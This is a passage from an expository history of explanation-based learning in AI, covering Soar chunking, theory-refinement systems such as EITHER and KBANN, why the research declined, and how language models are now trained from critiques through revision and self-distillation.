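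To include the missing condition, Soar would have to work out why no other rule had applied. Steier and colleagues wrote that this might be logically possible but was computationally intractable, and that the resulting chunks could be less efficient than the original problem solving. Including such conditions would have avoided one kind of error but made the utility problem worse, so Soar left them out.

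To help Soar recover from bad chunks, Laird (1988), in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, proposed correcting the program's decisions instead of its long-term knowledge, because Soar couldn't inspect its own rules. The corrections take place alongside normal processing and require no change to Soar's design, but they don't prevent it from learning bad rules.

Another safeguard was to check advice before learning from it. Steier and colleagues described a Soar program that solved simple algebraic equations and asked a person for help when it couldn't choose the next operation. The program verified that the suggested operation was correct and formed its new chunks during this check, so bad advice did not become a rule. But the check relied on the program's own knowledge of algebra, so it did not protect against errors in that knowledge.

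In *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (1990), Laird and colleagues went further and used guidance to change the domain theory itself. They demonstrated the method with a robot arm, a camera and real blocks. The method relied entirely on chunking, whereas most work on flawed theories combined explanations with learning from many examples.

### What a theory is worth in examples

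Mitchell and colleagues had expected that programs with imperfect theories would also need to learn from data. One early system, Lebowitz's UNIMEM, first searched the voting records of members of Congress for patterns, such as Midwestern members supporting farm subsidies, and then tried to explain each pattern from its domain theory. The explanations helped it discard or refine patterns. Mitchell and colleagues also considered the opposite order, in which a program explains each example first and then looks for what the generalized examples have in common.

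In either order, a theory can save examples by reducing the number of rules the program has to consider. A result given by Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, a review of the field, shows how large the saving can be:

```
m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + ln H)
```

Here H is the number of candidate rules, and m is the number of randomly drawn examples sufficient to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε on new cases.

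Suppose each example has 20 yes-or-no features. A simple rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it, which gives 3^20 candidates. 250 examples are enough to get the error rate down to 10%, with a 5% risk of missing that target. If a theory shows that only eight of the features matter, 118 are enough. But if the theory wrongly discards a relevant feature, the correct rule is no longer among the candidates, and the program can't learn it from any number of examples. A program with a flawed theory therefore has to be able to depart from it.

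### EITHER: repairing the rules

*A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement* (Mooney and Ourston, 1994) describes EITHER, a program that takes a flawed theory and a set of labelled examples and searches for the smallest change that makes the theory classify every example correctly. The theory may be too general, because it has an extra rule or a rule with too few conditions, or too specific, because it lacks a rule or has a rule with too many conditions. Many theories have both faults.

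The program works in four steps:

1. It tries to prove that each example belongs to each category. This identifies members that it can't prove and non-members that it can.
2. For each member it can't prove, it finds the smallest sets of assumptions that would complete a proof. Each assumption corresponds to a condition that it could delete from a rule.
3. It looks for a small set of deletions that would correct all the errors. It deletes conditions to let members in and whole rules to keep non-members out, and checks each deletion against all the examples.
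4. If a deletion would cause new errors, it learns a new rule or additional conditions from the relevant examples instead. For this it uses ID3, a program that builds decision trees.

Mooney and Ourston illustrated this with a theory of cups, in which a cup must be stable, liftable and able to hold liquid. To be liftable, an object must be light and graspable. Under the theory's three rules for graspability, an object is graspable if it has a handle, if it is small and made of styrofoam, or if it is small and ceramic. The training set has three cups and three other objects.

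Suppose the rule about handles is missing. Two of the cups have handles but aren't small, so EITHER can no longer prove that they are cups. The smallest repair is to delete "small" from the ceramic rule, which makes every ceramic object graspable. EITHER tests this repair, but one of the non-cups then counts as a cup, so it compares the two cups with the three non-cups instead. Having a handle is the only single feature that separates the two groups, so ID3 restores the missing rule.

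If the styrofoam rule has lost the condition "small", a wide styrofoam object is wrongly classified as a cup. Deleting the rule would also exclude a real cup, so EITHER compares that cup with the wide object, finds that they differ only in width, and restores the condition.

Mooney and Ourston also tested EITHER on a theory for recognizing promoters, the short stretches of DNA just before a gene where the cell begins to copy it. Each of the 106 examples was a sequence of 57 nucleotides, written with the letters A, C, G and T, and half of the sequences were promoters. The theory came from the biological literature and required particular letters at particular positions. It was so strict that it rejected every sequence, including all the promoters, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

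After 80 training examples, EITHER had raised accuracy on new sequences by 35 percentage points. It did better than ID3, which had no theory, at every training set size. ID3 needed more than 60 additional examples to reach 75% accuracy, so Mooney and Ourston estimated that the theory was worth about 60 examples. EITHER made most of its repairs by deleting conditions. It completely removed a requirement about the DNA's conformation, and the biologist who had encoded the theory agreed that this requirement had been weakly justified.

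In a second test, EITHER revised experts' rules for distinguishing 19 soybean diseases. The original rules gave each symptom a weight, and earlier researchers had reported 73% accuracy. EITHER could only handle strict if-then rules, so Mooney and Ourston dropped the weights and left out the less important symptoms. Accuracy fell to 12.3%. It rose to 51% when they let the program choose the closest match whenever the rules gave no disease or more than one.

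With up to 100 training examples, EITHER raised the 51% by 26 points, to about 77%, and it stayed ahead of ID3 throughout. But 77% is not far above the figure reported for the experts' original rules. Much of the gain therefore came from repairing errors introduced by forcing the experts' knowledge into strict logic.

### KBANN: turning the rules into a network

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a method that converts the theory into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by the weight of its link, and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold.

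KBANN gives each fact and each conclusion in the theory a unit. It sets the weight of a link to 4 if the rule requires the condition and −4 if the rule forbids it. The threshold depends on the kind of rule:

```
all conditions must hold:   threshold = 4 × (P − 1/2)
any one condition will do:  threshold = 4 × 1/2
```

P is the number of conditions the rule requires. For example, the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E" has a threshold of 10. If B, C and D are true and E is false, the total is 12, and the unit's output is about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is false or E is true, the total is 8, and the output drops to about 0.12. At the start, the network therefore gives the same answers as the rules, including the wrong ones.

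KBANN then adds input units for features that the rules don't mention, and extra links with weights close to zero. These additions have almost no effect at first, but they allow the network to learn from the missing features. Finally, KBANN trains the network with backpropagation, the standard method of comparing the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

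Towell and Shavlik had to make one change to the training. A network built from rules gives confident answers from the start, and training with the usual error formula changes a confident answer very little, even if it is wrong. They replaced that formula with cross-entropy, which corrects confident mistakes more strongly.

On the promoter task, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. An ordinary network needed more than 50 to come that close to its own final error rate. KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's with few examples and about four points lower with the largest training set. KBANN was also consistently at least five points more accurate than EITHER. Mooney and Ourston cited an accuracy of 92% for KBANN after training on 105 of the 106 examples.

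They suggested that the network did better because recognizing a promoter depends partly on whether enough positions match, rather than on whether one exact set does. A network can represent this by adding up evidence, whereas EITHER had to write a separate rule for each combination. However, the network is harder to interpret. When researchers translated its knowledge back into rules, they were much more complicated than EITHER's revised theory.

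Towell and Shavlik checked whether the rules helped only by giving the network a suitable layout. They built networks with the same units and links but replaced the weights that came from the rules with random ones. These networks did worse on new sequences than KBANN's networks. The content of the theory had therefore helped, even though the theory had recognized no promoters.

Their second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between stretches of DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and stretches that it removes. Each of the 3,190 examples was one of two types of boundary or neither. The rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, mainly because they labeled most examples "neither". They recognized 40% of one type of boundary and only 3% of the other.

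With few training examples, KBANN again had an error rate about 20 points lower than an ordinary network's. With the largest training set, its error rate was two points higher. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the splice-junction theory contained too little to help much, or that it kept the network from finding a solution very different from the theory. If the second explanation is right, a flawed theory that helps when data are scarce can hinder learning when data are plentiful.

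### Explanation-based neural networks

EITHER and KBANN start with rules that a person wrote. In explanation-based neural network learning, or EBNN, the prior knowledge is a set of neural networks that the program trained earlier. *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control* (Mitchell and Thrun, 1992) introduced the method for robots learning which actions to take.

For each training example, the program uses its earlier networks to explain the outcome. It then calculates the slope, or derivative, of the predicted outcome with respect to each feature, which is how much the prediction would change if that feature changed slightly. The program trains a new network to match the observed outcome, and the slopes influence how that network generalizes to other cases.

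The slopes give the program much of the information that the proof gives in EBL. In a version of the stacking problem, safety would have a slope of zero with respect to the box's colour, because colour doesn't affect safety. It would have a negative slope with respect to density, because a denser box is heavier and less safe. An observed outcome gives the program one point on a curve, and many curves pass through any point. A slope adds the curve's direction at that point, so each example is more informative.

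A wrong theory gives wrong slopes, but the outcomes still come from observation, so further examples can counteract the error. In *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1993) tested EBNN on a simulated robot task, where it needed significantly fewer examples than standard learning from data and worked with theories ranging from very strong to very weak.

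### How much error was tolerable

The promoter results show that a theory's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. The rules classified sequences no better than guessing, but they identified the positions that mattered and reduced the number of training examples needed by about 60. Their requirements were too strict, and EITHER could fix most of the problem by deleting some of them.

All the errors in the promoter theory were of this kind, so the test reveals little about theories that are too general, like the one behind the faulty stacking rule. Other tests covered a wider range of errors. Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged a theory and found that KBANN could still benefit from theories with significant misinformation.

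*Getting the Most from Flawed Theories* presents a method that classifies examples by the degree to which a theory proves them, so an incomplete proof still counts toward the classification. With this method, some flawed theories are almost perfectly accurate without any revision. The method can also identify theories so poor that it would be better to discard them and learn from the data alone.

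EITHER, KBANN and EBNN all tolerated errors in the theory because they had evidence that didn't come from it. In EITHER and KBANN, this evidence was labelled examples, and the labels had to be reliable. EITHER was guaranteed to produce a revised theory that fit all the training examples only if the data contained no errors. Unlike EBL, the hybrids needed dozens of examples instead of one, and they couldn't prove that what they had learned was correct.

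## Why did research on explanation-based learning stall?

The *Editorial* (1989) in the journal *Machine Learning* still listed explanation-based learning among the topics with new developments. Eight years later, Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, wrote that interest in learning for planning had declined and that work on macro-operators had nearly stopped. Neither gave publication counts, so the timing of the decline is based on the judgment of people who worked in the field.

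The utility problem and flawed theories made EBL harder to use, but researchers had found partial remedies for both. Other possible reasons for the decline are that EBL could only make programs faster, that the experiments on it were unreliable, and that data became easier to get than theories.

### Faster programs, but no new knowledge

In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) asked what it means for a program to learn something new. He used an idea that Allen Newell, one of Soar's designers, called the knowledge level, which is a description of a program's goals and knowledge that ignores how it works inside. At this level, a program that has certain facts also knows everything that follows from them, however long the deduction would take.

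Dietterich defined two kinds of learning:

- **Knowledge-level learning** increases what the program knows. Afterwards, what it knows settles every question that it settled before, and at least one more.
- **Symbol-level learning** improves the program's computational performance without changing what it knows.

LEX2, a program that solved integral calculus problems, learned only at the symbol level. It could already solve any solvable problem given enough time, and learning only made it faster. By contrast, the database program MRS gained knowledge when someone told it that Homer was a man, because it could then conclude that Homer was mortal. AQ11 gained knowledge by generalizing beyond its examples. From three objects labelled pretty or not pretty, it could conclude that everything big or red is pretty, which the examples don't prove.

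Dietterich later applied the distinction to the stacking problem in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*. He concluded that EBL and chunking address only symbol-level learning, because the program can already reach every answer before it sees an example.

But Dietterich called one consequence of this distinction "very unsatisfying". A chess grandmaster who studies for years learns only at the symbol level, because the best moves already follow from the rules. To avoid this conclusion, he divided the grandmaster into two systems. One contains the rules and could in principle search every possible game. The other is a store of familiar positions, which gains knowledge as it grows. Whether something counts as knowledge-level learning therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system.

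Knowledge-level learning isn't always better, either. Dietterich imagined a program that generates random statements and believes any that don't contradict its existing beliefs. The program learns at the knowledge level by his definition, although it has no evidence for anything it adds.

The distinction can't explain the decline by itself, because EBL researchers accepted the limitation from the start and interest kept growing for years.

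In 1986 Dietterich even thought that symbol-level learning had the better theoretical prospects. He saw it as a way to improve programs that generate possible solutions and then test them. A simple sorting program, for example, could generate every ordering of a list and check each one. A list of ten numbers has 3,628,800 orderings. If the program puts the smallest number first, it has moved part of the test into the generator, and only 362,880 orderings remain. Repeating this step for the rest of the list gives a standard sorting method.

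Inductive learning, in which a program generalizes beyond its examples, had no comparable theory. Dietterich thought one would be hard to develop because nobody could say what an ideal inductive learner would do. In a review of the field a few years later, he called Leslie Valiant's work a major breakthrough because it supplied a standard. Under Valiant's definition, a program has learned a concept if its rule is very likely to be approximately correct. Inductive learning now had a theory too, and inductive programs could add knowledge, which EBL could not.

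### Explanations that a program does not yet believe

Paul Rosenbloom, another of Soar's designers, disputed the claim that chunking could only speed up a program. In *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* (1990), he and Aasman argued that the limit came from using a theory in which the program already believed every statement. A theory can also contain statements the program does not yet believe.

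Suppose someone tells a program that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program's knowledge base lists dolphins as fish, but the program can also form the statement that dolphins are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded. It could have built this explanation before it was told about Fred, but there would have been little reason to accept it. The fact about Fred provides a reason, and the program can now add a rule based on the explanation to its knowledge base. EBL needs examples when used this way, whereas Etzioni's STATIC had matched PRODIGY without any.

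Rosenbloom and Aasman tested the idea by having Soar learn a concept called "good" from objects with a mobility, a shape and a size. The correct definition was that an object is good if it is mobile, whatever its shape or size. Soar had a hierarchy of categories for each feature, in which, for example, a square is regular and a polygon. It learned as follows:

1. A large, wheeled square is good. Soar stores every category that might matter: wheeled, mobile or any mobility; square, regular, polygon or any shape; and large or any size.
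2. A large, tracked ellipse is also good. Soar rejects wheeled, square, regular and polygon, because the new object belongs to none of them.
3. A large, stationary rectangle is not good. It fails to fit the remaining description only in its mobility, so Soar rejects "any mobility".

Soar has now learned that a good object must be mobile and can have any shape. It hasn't yet learned whether the object must be large, because all three examples were large.

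The experiment showed that chunking can be part of a program that learns by induction. However, the researchers had put the rules for making inductive leaps in the domain theory themselves. Rosenbloom and Aasman acknowledged that the generality of the learned concept depended only on what Soar chose to explain, not on chunking. They also required a theory that generated only plausible explanations. The reply therefore removed a limit on what EBL could learn, but researchers still had to supply a suitable theory.

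### Experiments that could favour either side

Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, examined how researchers compared programs with and without learning. Their main example used invented solution times for five problems. In it, EBL made three problems slower to solve but cut the time for the hardest from 6 seconds to about 1.1.

Researchers usually stopped a program that took too long on a problem. If they then added up the time spent on all the problems, the result depended on where they had set the limit:

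| Time limit per problem | Total without learning | Total with EBL | Apparent effect of EBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.975 seconds | 19% more time |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.476 seconds | 16% more time |
| 3 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 3.613 seconds | 20% less time |
| Long enough to solve every problem | 7.5 seconds | 3.613 seconds | 52% less time |

An unsolved problem adds only the time limit to the total. With a one-second limit, the hardest problem adds one second to the total for the program without learning, although solving it would have taken six seconds.

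Another method compared only the problems that both programs solved. In the example, this made EBL appear to need 62% more time under the two shorter limits and 69% more under the three-second limit. These results are more stable, but they leave out the hardest problem, where EBL helps most. Segre and colleagues considered this method biased against learning.

The choice of measurement also caused trouble. Computing time depends on programming details that have little to do with learning, such as how the program looks up its rules. With a two-second limit, the invented program took 3.5 seconds in total without learning. With EBL, it took 2.82 seconds using the fastest lookup method and 3.613 seconds using the slowest, so the same learning could appear to speed the program up or slow it down. Counting search steps avoids this problem but usually favours EBL, because it ignores the extra time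 each step tends to take after learning.

Segre and colleagues found several of these difficulties in Paul O'Rorke's study, one of the most complete. O'Rorke had rebuilt the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, and tested it on 52 problems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. His limits on the search would normally have put EBL at a disadvantage, but an unusual feature of the program favoured EBL, and it was hard to tell which effect was larger.

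The subject matter was also unsuitable for testing EBL. The theory had only two rules and five facts, and any statement that held for one set of propositions held for every other set. EBL therefore had little chance to do better than a program that memorized results. In some experiments of this kind, the program stored propositions that it had failed to prove and that might have been false.

Segre and colleagues did not claim the earlier conclusions were wrong. They had invented their five-problem figures, but reported that some real data from their own repeat of the Logic Theorist experiments behaved the same way. Their criticism weakens conclusions drawn from total times, including some that found EBL harmful. It weakens the evidence on expensive chunks less, because the Soar researchers had measured the slowdown and also traced it to a growing number of partial matches.

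Poor experiments probably made it harder for EBL researchers to persuade others, but other fields had similar problems. Segre and colleagues noted that researchers in logic programming, search and theorem proving were also struggling to find good measures. In *Unifying Themes in Empirical and Explanation-Based Learning*, Langley (1989) thought that different measures of performance and rhetoric about which method was superior had made EBL and inductive learning seem further apart than they were.

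### Hand-written theories and collected data

Langley wrote in 1997 that machine learning researchers had changed both their methods and the problems they studied. In 1986 most of them studied programs that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996 they also worked on neural networks, probabilistic methods and programs that stored past cases. But much of the research by then dealt with simple classification, or with reinforcement learning for simple actions, instead of complex tasks such as planning.

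Langley gave three reasons for this. A public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, had made it very easy to test programs that learned from labelled examples. Companies wanted to find patterns in their data, which rewarded work on classification. The mathematics of temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from delayed rewards, also attracted many researchers. These reasons explain why other work had become easier and more rewarding, but none is evidence that EBL had failed. Langley regretted the change and was urging the field to return to research on complete intelligent agents, so he had a motive to stress convenience over scientific merit.

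Writing and repairing theories remained difficult. In his review, Dietterich described ODYSSEUS, a program that followed a physician's questions during a diagnosis and tried to explain each one. When the physician suspected meningitis and asked about visual problems, the program could not explain the question, but it could complete the explanation by assuming that photophobia, a painful sensitivity to light, is evidence of acute meningitis. It then had to check this rule against past cases or with the physician. Dietterich noted that the method worked mainly for theories that were nearly complete.

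DeJong came to think that completing the theory was impossible in principle for most of the real world. In *Toward Robust Real-World Inference*, he wrote that statistical methods had largely replaced logical inference in AI because they were more robust in the real world. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Science, and Explanation-Based Learning* (2009), he traced the failures of early AI to theories that had no formal connection to the world they described. He considered this a "deeper flaw" than the missing knowledge that researchers had blamed.

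His example was the rule that birds fly. To make it true, someone would have to exclude penguins, dead birds, birds with broken wings, and so on without end. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the qualification problem. A program trained on labelled observations at least has a direct connection to what it is learning about.

DeJong still thought prior knowledge was useful. He compared people with a statistical program at classifying images. People needed perhaps fewer than 100 examples and made almost no errors, while the program needed 60,000 and had an error rate of 1.2%. When the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way, people's error rate rose to 50%, but the program did as well as before because it had never used the spatial arrangement that people relied on.

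He also gave the example of telling a ketch from a schooner, both two-masted sailing boats. Pictures of the two look very similar, and a program that learns only from examples may need a great many. A hint that the difference lies in which mast is taller makes the task easy, even though it doesn't say which boat is which. DeJong wanted to use theories to suggest explanations and data to judge them. He was promoting a new form of EBL, so his account is not neutral either, but he was criticizing an approach he had helped to create.

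More broadly, Mitchell (2026) said in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that researchers had tried for 50 years to write intelligent programs by hand, and had discovered about a decade earlier that training them was easier and much more successful. In the same programme, Dietterich recalled that researchers at the first machine learning workshop, in 1980, believed each learning problem had a right answer, which they expected to be a logical expression. If a program found a different rule that was just as accurate on the training data, they considered that rule wrong.

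The shift to data is the best-supported explanation for the decline, and it fits the timing. It also explains why the symbol-level limitation came to matter more. Since EBL could add nothing to its theory, someone had to write all the knowledge first. That requirement was reasonable while the alternatives were weak, but it stopped being reasonable once data could provide knowledge that nobody had written down.

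### What survived

Some researchers kept working on the old problems. Soar is still used in research and still includes chunking. Langley reported that Manuela Veloso and others had continued to develop PRODIGY, but they did so by storing past plans with the reasons behind them and reusing those plans on large logistics problems.

Researchers also used EBL for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. A grammar that covers a whole language allows many structures for each sentence, which makes parsing slow. Most of these structures rarely occur in a limited setting such as questions about train times. According to Sima'an's *Explanation-Based Learning of Data-Oriented Parsing*, Manny Rayner introduced EBL to language processing in 1988 as a way to specialize a broad grammar for one such setting. The program learns larger grammatical patterns from sentences whose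 structure is already known. The resulting parser is faster but can't handle some sentences that the full grammar covers.

Sima'an tried to avoid this loss by keeping the full parser and adding a partial one that deals only with the predictable parts of a sentence. His program looks for sequences of grammatical categories that almost always form a unit, such as the one in "from Amsterdam to Utrecht". It chooses between overlapping sequences by a score:

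```
score = number of times the sequence forms a unit × (its length − 1)
```

Sima'an, who cited Minton's work on the utility problem, used a score that estimates how useful a sequence of symbols is from many examples. A sequence of four symbols that forms a unit 50 times scores 150, because replacing it with one symbol each time removes 150 symbols from the examples. In a pilot test, the method greatly reduced the number of possible structures with little loss of coverage.

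Parsing suited EBL unusually well. Linguists had already annotated large collections of sentences, which supplied both the examples and their explanations. The collections also showed how often each pattern occurred, and the full parser could handle any sentences the learned patterns missed.

### Learning from conflicts in logic solvers

The closest relative of EBL in wide use today is conflict-driven clause learning. Solvers use it to decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. Engineers turn problems such as checking a circuit design into formulas of this kind. Suppose a formula includes these conditions:

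```
if A then B
if B and C then E
if C then not E
```

The solver guesses that A is true, so B must be true. It then guesses that D and C are true. Now E has to be both true and false, which is a conflict. The solver traces the reasons and finds that E must be true because of B and C, and false because of C. So it adds a condition, or clause, that B and C can't both be true. It undoes its guesses about C and D, keeps A, and concludes that C is false.

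The solver has learned a general lesson from one explained failure. The lesson leaves out D, which played no part in the conflict, just as the stacking rule left out the colour of the box. It also uses B instead of A, so it applies even when B is true for some other reason.

The new clause follows from the original formula, so this is symbol-level learning. The formula states the whole problem, so the solver needs no theory of the outside world. A clause refers to particular variables with only two possible values, so testing it doesn't set off an exponential search like those that slowed Soar. Very large numbers of clauses still slow a solver down, and solvers regularly delete those that have been of little use, much as PRODIGY discarded rules. The drawback is that a learned clause normally helps only with the formula it came from, whereas the stacking rule applied to new objects.

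The similarity doesn't prove that clause learning came from EBL. In 1977, before EBL had its name, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman's program EL analysed electronic circuits. It recorded combinations of assumptions that led to a contradiction so that it would not try them again. Dietterich discussed EL and LEX2 together in 1986, as two ways of using a test to guide a search. Researchers who worked on circuit design developed the solver GRASP, which helped establish modern clause learning in 1996.

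A year later, Langley wrote that machine learning researchers had almost entirely ignored constraint-satisfaction problems, which include these logical formulas. He knew of a few exceptions, including work by Minton. This history fits parallel development from some shared earlier ideas better than direct descent from EBL, although it doesn't rule out some influence.

### What researchers refuted, absorbed and dropped

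Experiments refuted the assumption that a correct rule is always worth keeping if its terms are easy to test, but not the basic method of deriving a general rule from one explained example.

Other fields absorbed much of the rest of EBL or developed it separately. Dietterich described EBL as a generalized form of caching, in which a program stores results to avoid recomputing them. He also noted that existing techniques for transforming programs could derive the same rules. Researchers used related ideas in parsers and logic solvers, where the theory was already available.

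Researchers largely dropped the more ambitious plan of having a program use a hand-written theory to learn about everyday life from single events, as DeJong's program had learned about kidnapping. They did so mainly because such theories were too hard to write and keep correct, not because an experiment had shown that one explained example is too little to learn from. Language models reopen the question because they get their background knowledge from text rather than from hand-written rules. That knowledge is much broader than any EBL theory, but nobody can list what it contains or guarantee that it is true.

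## How do language models learn from critiques today?

Developers use critiques to change a model's behaviour in several ways. Some use the critique to improve an answer, then train the model only on the improved answer. Others include the critique in the training text. Still others leave the model's weights unchanged and save the critique for the model to reread. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders training methods by how much they compress the feedback, from whole critiques down to a single number.

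Suppose a coat costs $80, a sale takes 25% off, and a coupon takes another 10% off the sale price. A model asked for the final price writes: "25% + 10% = 35%. 35% of $80 is $28, so the coat costs $52." A critic responds: "The first step adds the two discounts. The coupon takes 10% off the sale price, not off the original $80." The right answer is $54, because the sale price is $60 and the coupon takes off $6.

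### Training on the revised answer

In the simplest method, the model revises its solution with the critique in its context and gets an answer of $54. Developers then fine-tune it on the problem and the revised solution, without the critique.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, called this imitation learning from language feedback. Their programming experiments had four steps:

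1. The model attempts a task, and the researchers collect the programs that fail a set of tests.
2. A person writes what is wrong with each program and how to fix it.
3. A second model rewrites the program using the comment.
4. The researchers keep the rewritten programs that pass the tests and fine-tune the first model on them.

In one task, the program had to add up every other number in a list, but it added up all of them. The comment pointed this out and suggested selecting every second number first. Only the task and the corrected program went into the training data.

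Before any fine-tuning, the 6.1-billion-weight model solved 26% of the test tasks on the first try. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 22%, while fine-tuning on the revised programs raised it to 36%. The revised programs also worked better than programs that people had repaired by hand. However, the test set had only 100 tasks, and the second model had learned from human repairs.

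Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used the model's own critiques instead of human comments on individual answers. The model answered a prompt designed to elicit harmful content, criticized its answer using a written principle, and then revised the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. Tayal and colleagues credit this work with showing that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. But because the same model wrote and criticized the answers, a fault it couldn't recognize could survive both the critique and the revision.

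With this method, a critique affects training only through the revised answer. A false reason in the critique does no harm if the revision is correct and doesn't repeat it. But a good reason also has no effect beyond the revision, so the model has to generalize from the corrected calculation alone.

### Teaching the model to work without the critique

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the critique in its context. Training makes the student more likely to produce what the teacher produces.

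The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from scores, and the most common baseline in these experiments is a method called GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average:

```
advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group
```

If two of eight attempts at the coat problem are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A critique can help then by leading the model to an answer it would not have found on its own.

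Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had the model attempt a problem x, receive a critique, and write a second attempt y₁. Their self-distillation loss then treats the second attempt as if it were an answer to the problem alone:

```
loss = − average of  A × log π(y₁ | x)

A = score of y₁ − average score of the first attempts
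```

Here π(y₁ | x) is the probability that the model would write y₁ without the first attempt or the critique in its context. Minimizing the loss raises this probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a second attempt that gives $54 has an A of 0.75, and one that still gives $52 has an A of −0.25.

Comparing second attempts with one another fails when the critiques work well. If 95% of second attempts succeed, all eight in a group succeed about 66% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, even though the student may still get the problem wrong on the first attempt. Comparing second attempts with first attempts avoids this.

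The loss is slightly biased because the second attempts came from the model with the critique in its context. An exact correction would multiply each term by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each token is 2% less likely without the critique, the ratio for a 300-token answer is about 0.002. Such extreme ratios made training unstable, so Song and colleagues left the correction out. They also tried training only on correct second attempts, which is close to the method of Chen and colleagues. This did worse, and they pointed out that the model then learns nothing from failed revisions.

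The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The full method combined the self-distillation loss with ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. Song and colleagues compared it with two versions of GRPO, one that trained on single attempts and one that also trained on revisions after a critique. All results below are for first attempts without a critique.

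| Task | Before training | GRPO, single attempts | GRPO with critiques and revisions | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
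| LitBench (stories, scored out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |

The gains were large on puzzles and small in mathematics. Song and colleagues attributed this to the puzzles' training and test problems being more alike. Some of the advantage over single-attempt GRPO may come from the larger model's knowledge. But the version of GRPO with revisions had critiques too, and except on Binary Matrix it was at most slightly better than single-attempt GRPO. Self-distillation also did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct.

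In mathematics and puzzles, a program can check the answer. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to a different kind of task, in which a model imitates people, such as by playing a literary character or making the mistakes a student would make. It puts first attempts and revisions into the same GRPO group. Across ten such tasks, the average score of an 8-billion-weight model rose from 0.533 to 0.678 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.726 with critiques. Most of the improvement therefore came from scores alone, and ordinary GRPO did slightly better than training with critiques on two of the tasks.

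### Scoring the original mistake

A second form of self-distillation doesn't need a revised answer. The teacher goes through the student's original attempt and calculates, at each position, how likely every possible next token would be with the critique in its context. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

```
loss = sum over positions t of
       KL( P(next token | problem, critique, text so far)
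           ‖ P(next token | problem, text so far) )
```

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the model has written "25%" and the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and "of" a probability of 0.1. With the critique, the teacher gives "+" 0.2 and "of" 0.8, because the right calculation starts with 25% of $80. The divergence at this position is about 1.36. A few words later the model has written "35% of $80 is", and both teacher and student give "$28" a high probability because the arithmetic in that step is correct, so the divergence is close to zero. Ideally, training would therefore change the faulty step and leave the rest unchanged.

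*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) used this approach with feedback such as the results of running a program. The method needed fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same performance on reasoning tasks, and its advantage grew with model size. With weaker models it could do worse than GRPO, because the teacher has little to pass on if it can't use the feedback.

Many researchers give the teacher a correct reference solution instead of a critique, but the change in probabilities is then much less focused. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that a reference solution pushes the student to change even its correct steps, because another solution inevitably differs in wording and approach. Critiques that followed the student's solution step by step beat reference solutions by 5.27 percentage points and GRPO by 16.11 points.

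In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) measured how much probabilities changed just after known errors. When the teacher had a reference solution in its context, they changed hardly more after errors than after correct sentences. When it had a critique, they changed clearly more after errors, and the teacher lowered the probability of the student's faulty continuation. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, with a critique, words such as "Wait" and "But" became the most likely next token at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. With a reference solution, both figures were 4.9%.

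They explained this by arguing that finding an error requires searching the student's solution for a discrepancy with the reference. A critic does this while writing the critique, but a model that only calculates probabilities for an existing text never does. Of the critique's two parts, the quote of the faulty sentence did more to help the teacher react in the right place, and the reason did more to lower the probability of the faulty continuation.

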